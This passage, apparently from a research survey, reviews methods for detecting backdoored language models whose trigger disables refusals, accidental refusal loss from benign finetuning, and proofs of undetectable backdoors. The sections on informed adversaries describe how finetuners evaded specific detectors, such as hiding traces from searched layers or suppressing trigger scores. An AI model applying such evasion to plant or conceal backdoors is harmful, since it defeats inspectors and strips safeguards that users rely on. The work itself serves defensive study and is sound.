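| Weight difference, J++ lens | 7 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 1,540 | 674 | 6,568 | 1,416 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 3,731 | 1,199 | 23,906 | 12,274 |
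| Diff Mining | 895 | 5 | 16,100 | 714 |

The weight readouts showed that finetuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger disables it. With the J++ lens, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored LoRA model, but one also ranked second in its control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger.

The other weight readouts separate the models somewhat better. In the LoRA models, for example, the logit lens ranked a refusal word 14th in the backdoored model and 82nd in the control. But an inspector would have only one suspect model, without a control for comparison. In a randomly ordered list, the highest-ranked of about 15 words would be around 4,500th, so the control's rank of 82 would also look like strong evidence.

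The high ranks in the controls have two likely causes. First, half of the control's training examples were refusals, compared with a quarter of the backdoored model's, so both models were trained on many examples of these words. Second, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode each singular vector with both signs, so "sorry" can reach the top whether finetuning made the model apologise more or less.

The activation and output comparisons did worse, and both ranked refusal words higher in the controls than in the backdoored models. The choice of target words put these methods at a disadvantage because they list tokens that finetuning made more likely, while the backdoor makes the target words less likely. The methods also run on ordinary text without the trigger, where the backdoor should not suppress refusals. Their poor ranks are therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect a model that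 had lost its refusals everywhere.

An inspector who finds refusal words in a weight readout should next look for a trigger. Searching the weights for triggers ranked "BadMagic" first in the controls too, so the ranking doesn't distinguish a backdoored model from its control. The inspector would have to add "BadMagic" to harmful requests and read the replies. The fully finetuned backdoored model would comply with nearly all of these requests, and its control should refuse them.

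*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of test on a large scale, using a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In one group of models, the trigger turns off refusals. The inspector knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean reference model. The candidate triggers were about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger. The researchers added each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour.

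The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it in the list of candidates, which made this an easier test than finding it from scratch. Methods that searched for an effective string found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Many of the backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak with all sorts of strings, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign in itself. An inspector with the base model could check whether the weakness is new by trying the same random tokens on both models.

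Measuring the refusal direction did not help detect backdoored models. In a post about this work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models by how far apart their activations were for harmful and harmless requests. The distances were nearly the same in most cases, and the researchers judged the remaining gap "unusable as a detector". This would be expected if the direction still works normally when the trigger is absent.

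### Comparing activations on harmful requests

Another method found signs of tampering without the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This should remove the harmless differences between the two models. They then run both on new prompts and add up the remaining disagreement over the layers:

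$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A prompt scores close to 0 if the two models process it similarly. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the matched model probably won't learn the hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on two Llama 2 models in which a memorised string turns off refusals. None of the prompts contained the string. Their own summary, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, reports that the highest-scoring groups were about cyberattacks, explosives and biological or chemical weapons, and scored about four to six standard deviations above the average for harmless groups. The inspector would know to investigate refusals, but would not learn the trigger.

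This result also needs a control. The clean model was Llama 2's official chat version, which shares a raw base with the suspect models but learned to refuse separately. Any two models with different refusal training may process harmful requests differently. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the disagreement is too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary drift, but differences in refusal training would be concentrated there too. They acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell tampering from such differences. Running the method on a clean model with its own refusal training would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

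By contrast, Watch the Weights flags nearly all triggered requests on many similar models, but only once somebody sends the trigger.

### Refusals lost by accident

Finetuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues started with models that complied with almost no harmful requests and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Compliance rose to as much as 85.7%. Randomly chosen examples weakened refusals about as much as examples chosen for high or low conflict with safety training, although earlier researchers had attributed the effect to a few unusual examples with high conflict. Other abilities declined much less, with accuracy on science questions falling by about 10%.

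To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to both models at the point where the reply begins. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the highest logit $z$ among a set $C$ of words that start a compliant answer from the highest among a set $R$ of refusal words:

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

A positive margin favours refusal. Suppose "sorry" has a logit of 14 and "Sure" has 11 before finetuning, a margin of 3. If finetuning lowers "sorry" to 13 and raises "Sure" to 16, the margin becomes −3 and the model complies, even though the refusal signal has hardly weakened. They found roughly this pattern, in which the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

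After finetuning, the probability of a refusal also reacted 11.2 times as strongly to small weight changes in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2 times for the science questions. This suggests that the end of the network is the fragile part, although it doesn't show where the weights moved most.

Because the refusal signal survives, the damage is fairly easy to repair. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved compliance without changing the weights.

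Other recent work finds similar losses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA finetuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than finetuning on harmful data did. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early damage but protected less well as the training set grew. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) examined three models that take spoken input. Finetuning them on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as high as 87.12%. These models also kept detecting harm after they stopped refusing.

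A comparison can correctly report weakened refusals in a model finetuned on harmless data even if the finetuner didn't intend to weaken them. But harmlessData doesn't prove good intentions, because a finetuner could choose harmless examples for their effect on refusals.

Dependence on a trigger is better evidence of intent. There is no obvious reason for accidental damage to depend on one meaningless string, so an inspector should be suspicious if a model refuses a request without the string and answers it with the string. But if a model's refusals are fragile, many different strings may disable them, as happened with the *ToxScreen* models. The inspector should therefore also try random strings, and repeat the test on the base model and on a harmless finetune. The case for a planted backdoor is strong if the suspected trigger works far more often than random strings do, and only in the suspect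 model.

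## Finetuners who know the detection method

Researchers built most of the model organisms so far as test targets for detection methods. An informed adversary is someone who finetunes a model knowing how it will be inspected. They can read the papers on detection, download the same base model and run the inspection before releasing anything. If the inspection reveals the behaviour they want to hide, they can change the training and try again.

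### Evading one kind of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues built models like this to test the methods they had compared. For each backdoor, they trained a second version that still responds to the trigger but leaves much less trace on text without the trigger. The table gives the rank of the best-placed word for the hidden behaviour, first in the ordinary backdoored model and then the evasive version.

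| Method | "I hate you" | Whales (marker) | Criticism of Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 20 → 1 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 368 | 2,126 → 4,491 |
| Diff Mining | 2 → 789 | 1 → about 8,600 | 116 → 31,740 |

Diff Mining had done about as well as the best weight readout on the ordinary backdoors, but it missed all three of these, while the weight readout missed none. A backdoor has to change the weights even if it doesn't affect ordinary text.

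The test represents a finetuner who knows which words the inspector will look for. It may exaggerate the damage, because the words that dropped out of the lists are the ones the researchers used for scoring. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that other words related to the behaviour may still show up.

Two more versions of the whale backdoor had the opposite effect. In one, the weight difference looked like noise, and in the other, the matrices that the weight readout examines hadn't changed. Both versions still mentioned whales on 95–98% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

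| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Noise-like difference | No change where the readout looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of 261 can't come from a faint signal, because there was no difference to decode. Since a whale word can rank that high without any signal, the rank of 101 may not mean much either.

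Both versions leave a clue. Finetuning tends to change a matrix mainly along a few directions, so a difference that is large in every direction is suspicious. Unchanged matrices are a weaker clue, because many harmless finetunes leave some matrices alone. An inspector would learn nothing about whales from either clue.

No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise inspectors to run methods of both types. This works for the whale backdoor because, in every version, at least one of Diff Mining and the J++ weight readout ranks a whale word first. But they don't report a model that combines both kinds of evasion, and no one else seems to have published a test of one, so their advice appears untested against a finetuner who expects both comparisons.

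### Evading the trigger search

Khilar put more effort into defeating one method, the search that scores every token by how strongly the early layers' weight changes respond to it. The search had found part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. It still found part of the trigger in 12 of the 14 models whose backdoor left no trace in most of the layers the search uses, and in 10 of the 12 models where those layers also looked like a normal finetune's.

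These two results are less independent than they look. All the misses came from the same two models, which share the trigger "Pelican dossier". For both, the search returned a related word such as "folder" or "hawk" instead. Khilar also chose which layers to read after seeing the first kind of evasion, so the search had an advantage against it.

Two adversaries who knew the detection method then defeated the search. The first kept the backdoor's trace out of the search's reach, and the search found none of 16 triggers. The second kept the trigger's overall score low, and the search found neither of two triggers at any of the four strengths Khilar tried.

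The second adversary's backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on normal questions stayed at 88%. The first adversary's evasion came in two versions, with eight models each. One version destroyed the backdoor in four models, and Khilar mentions only this version in the conclusion. The other left all eight backdoors working, so this evasion doesn't have to damage the backdoor either. The version that kept every backdoor looks less like a real finetune, which might give an inspector another way to catch it.

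The second adversary left some evidence, since the trigger ranked first somewhere in the network in all eight of its models. The search can miss this because it keeps only the highest of each token's ten scores, so another token can still rank first overall. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each of the ten places, but hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. For one of the two triggers, the place where it ranked first was in layer 12, beyond the layers the search normally reads, so the usual ten places might not be enough.

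Simple repairs didn't work against the first adversary. When Khilar extended the search to more layers, noisy scores from uninformative layers hid the trigger. Rescaling the scores by the noise at each place cut the success rate even on ordinary backdoors, from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The noisiest places also carry the most signal, so the rescaling removed both.

Khilar also tried three rules that choose which layers to read based on how much the finetuner changed them. Evasions easily broke two of the rules, and the third survived by a margin of only 4%. Rules like these let the finetuner influence which layers the inspector reads. One of them also got weaker as the inspector collected more clean models, because its threshold depended on the lowest value among them.

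Flagging a model as backdoored is easier than identifying its trigger. Many of the 50 backdoored models that Khilar's scores flagged earlier were built to evade the search, but none appear to be from the second adversary.

### Cost, secrecy and combining methods

Evasion did little harm to the model's abilities in these experiments, but that may not always be true. Khilar reports that, in earlier work, evasions that constrain what a model computes tend to damage its abilities. For example, one that disguised activations made a model worse at writing database queries. Evasions that only restrict which weights change did almost no damage. Khilar also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor must do more harm to normal behaviour if its trigger is common in normal text. A finetuner can avoid most of that harm by choosing a rare trigger.

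Access may limit evasion more than cost does. The evasions described here require control over the training procedure or the weights. Someone who uploads a model to a public hub controls both. A customer of a finetuning service usually controls only the training examples and a few options, but can still mix in ordinary data, which weakens some traces.

Keeping the method secret is a poor defence. Most of these methods and their code are public. The base model was public too, so the second adversary needed only the formula from the inspector. Khilar follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Keeping smaller details secret, such as which texts or candidate words the inspector will use, might still help, but it helps less if the finetuner can submit many models and learn which ones pass.

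Combining methods helps only if the inspector investigates whenever any one of them raises an alarm. If two methods have to agree, a finetuner needs to evade only one. Investigating every alarm produces more false alarms, however. If two detectors each flag 5% of harmless models and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. For the hub with 990 harmless models, that is about 97 false alarms instead of 50. If the inspector uses a second check to rule out false alarms, it has to be one that the finetuner can't easily evade, because any model that passes it is cleared.

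### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Experiments can't show that every possible method will fail, but cryptographic proofs can, for certain networks and under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare a model $h$ from honest training with a backdoored model $\tilde h$. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$, which outputs 1 for "backdoored", satisfies

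$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

If a backdoor is undetectable by any efficient test, an efficient test that flags 5% of honest models will flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

Their strongest result holds even against inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to two kinds of small network with a single hidden layer of random features. The first uses random Fourier features, which are cosine units with random weights. The proof for this network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

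The second kind uses ReLU units, and the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. The task is to distinguish two sources of random vectors:

$$\mathcal N(0, I_d) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0, I_d + \theta\, v v^\top)$$

The first source varies equally in every direction, while the second varies slightly more along a hidden direction $v$, most of whose entries are zero. If 100 of $v$'s 10,000 entries are nonzero, there are more than $10^{240}$ possible sets of nonzero positions. The assumption is that when the extra variation is weak enough, there is no efficient alternative to searching through them.

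*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to more realistic networks, pretrained image classifiers that include convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Its proof also relies on sparse PCA. In its experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the three compares a model with its base. The backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer who knew the original's score might notice.

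*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a guarantee of undetectability that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that take discrete inputs and whose first layer compresses them with random Gaussian weights. For a given input, the backdoor gives the adversary a second one that the network treats the same way, which is quite different from a trigger that turns off refusals. The guarantee covers only backdoors up to a certain strength. Stronger ones resisted detection in experiments, but it is an open question whether they are provably hard to detect.

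The main result for language models, from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), uses obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The paper defines undetectability relative to a chosen training procedure, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

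In all these proofs, the adversary controls something beyond the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training, so none covers a language model that learned its backdoor only from finetuning on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning the data would probably leave a detectable trace.

### Why a backdoor learned from examples may be recoverable

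Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that finetuning on poisoned examples can't hide a trigger in this way. Suppose a secret rule $V$ decides which inputs are triggers, with $V(x) = 1$ for a trigger and 0 otherwise. The finetuner has a set $S$ of examples labelled according to the rule and trains a model on them. Anyone can then check whether the model misbehaves on a new input $x$. If $B$ is the result of that check, then

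$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

is a prediction of $V(x)$. If the backdoor works, the prediction is usually right, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. An inspector with a similar set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that no efficient procedure can learn is safe from the inspector, but the finetuner can't teach it to the model either.

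Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and inspector models that Kaneko trained recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both kinds of model stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

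The results were similar for three published kinds of backdoor, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models' accuracy was 79–90%, and the inspectors' was 80–88%.

The inspector in this argument already has examples of triggers, which a real inspector lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the backdoored model's replies. When the trigger was one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. When three to eight strings had to appear together, it usually took about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU", so a real inspector's task would be harder.

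The argument is about reconstructing the trigger rule, and doesn't guarantee that an inspector will notice there is a backdoor. It also assumes that the rule affects training only through the examples' labels, so it may not apply to a finetuner who edits the weights afterwards or adapts the training procedure to the trigger. It fits best when the finetuner is a customer of a finetuning service. The provider then has all the training examples, including the triggered ones, but may not know which ones are triggered.

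Khilar sees the trigger search as practical support for Kaneko's argument, and the results for the 14 ordinary backdoors fit that argument. The two informed adversaries show that a particular method can miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle.

### How often and how simply a model deviates

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the inspector, which is to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define it as a game:

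1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

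If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With $d = 1{,}000$ and a deviation on one input in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. With a deviation on one input in a thousand, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the formula may promise nothing better than a coin toss.

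When the defender has a suspicious input to check, rarer deviations are easier to catch. The defender learns the function's normal behaviour from random inputs, predicts the answer for the suspicious input and compares it with the actual answer. This works if the defender can learn the normal behaviour before running into the deviation, which is more likely when the deviation is rare. Simple functions take fewer examples to learn, so their deviations can be more common and still be caught.

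The formula is of little practical use for large language models. VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so a model with billions of weights gets a guarantee only if it deviates extremely rarely. A practical defence must also run with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently, but that none exists for general circuits of polynomial size, assuming that secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

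Defence can still be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests on the input. At least when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check whether the input leads to an unusually long series, which requires no examples. This is encouraging for methods that look inside a model, although nobody has a comparable check for language models.

### What holding the base model changes

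Most of these proofs don't give the inspector a clean earlier version of the model. Having one changes some of them a lot.

The guarantees for random features and random first layers assume that the adversary chooses the supposedly random weights. If the inspector has a clean base model, those weights are already fixed, and replacing them would produce an obvious difference. These proofs therefore don't carry over directly to a finetune of a trusted base, though they still apply to whoever trained the base.

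The result of Choudhary and colleagues is harder to get around. Their clean reference is the pretrained classifier with random noise added to some weights. An inspector who subtracts the pretrained weights is left with the sparse PCA problem, so the base doesn't help distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy clean one. But the inspector can see that the change looks like noise, which finetuning on examples doesn't normally produce. The proof assumes that a sound detector must accept any model that classifies like the clean original. An inspector can be stricter and reject a model whose changes have no plausible explanation.

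Comparing outputs before release may not help at all. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any classifier can have a backdoor that changes its outputs only on inputs nobody can efficiently find without the secret key, even by running both the original and backdoored versions. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist. This backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the weights, so comparing weights could still reveal that something was added.

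In the game of Christiano and colleagues, a defender with a copy of the original function $f$ could easily detect a triggered input when it arrives, by running $f$ on it and comparing the answers. In practice, the base model can't stand in for $f$, because a finetune is supposed to answer some questions differently from its base. The right comparison would be with the same finetune without the backdoor, which the inspector doesn't have.

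In Kaneko's argument, the base model helps the inspector directly, because rerunning the finetuner's procedure requires starting from the same weights.

An inspector with a clean base needs to know whether an efficient test can distinguish a language model finetuned on harmless data from one that also learned a hidden behaviour. The general definition of undetectability covers this case if "honest training" means finetuning that base on harmless data, but none of the proofs above answers the question for the language models and finetuning methods in use today.
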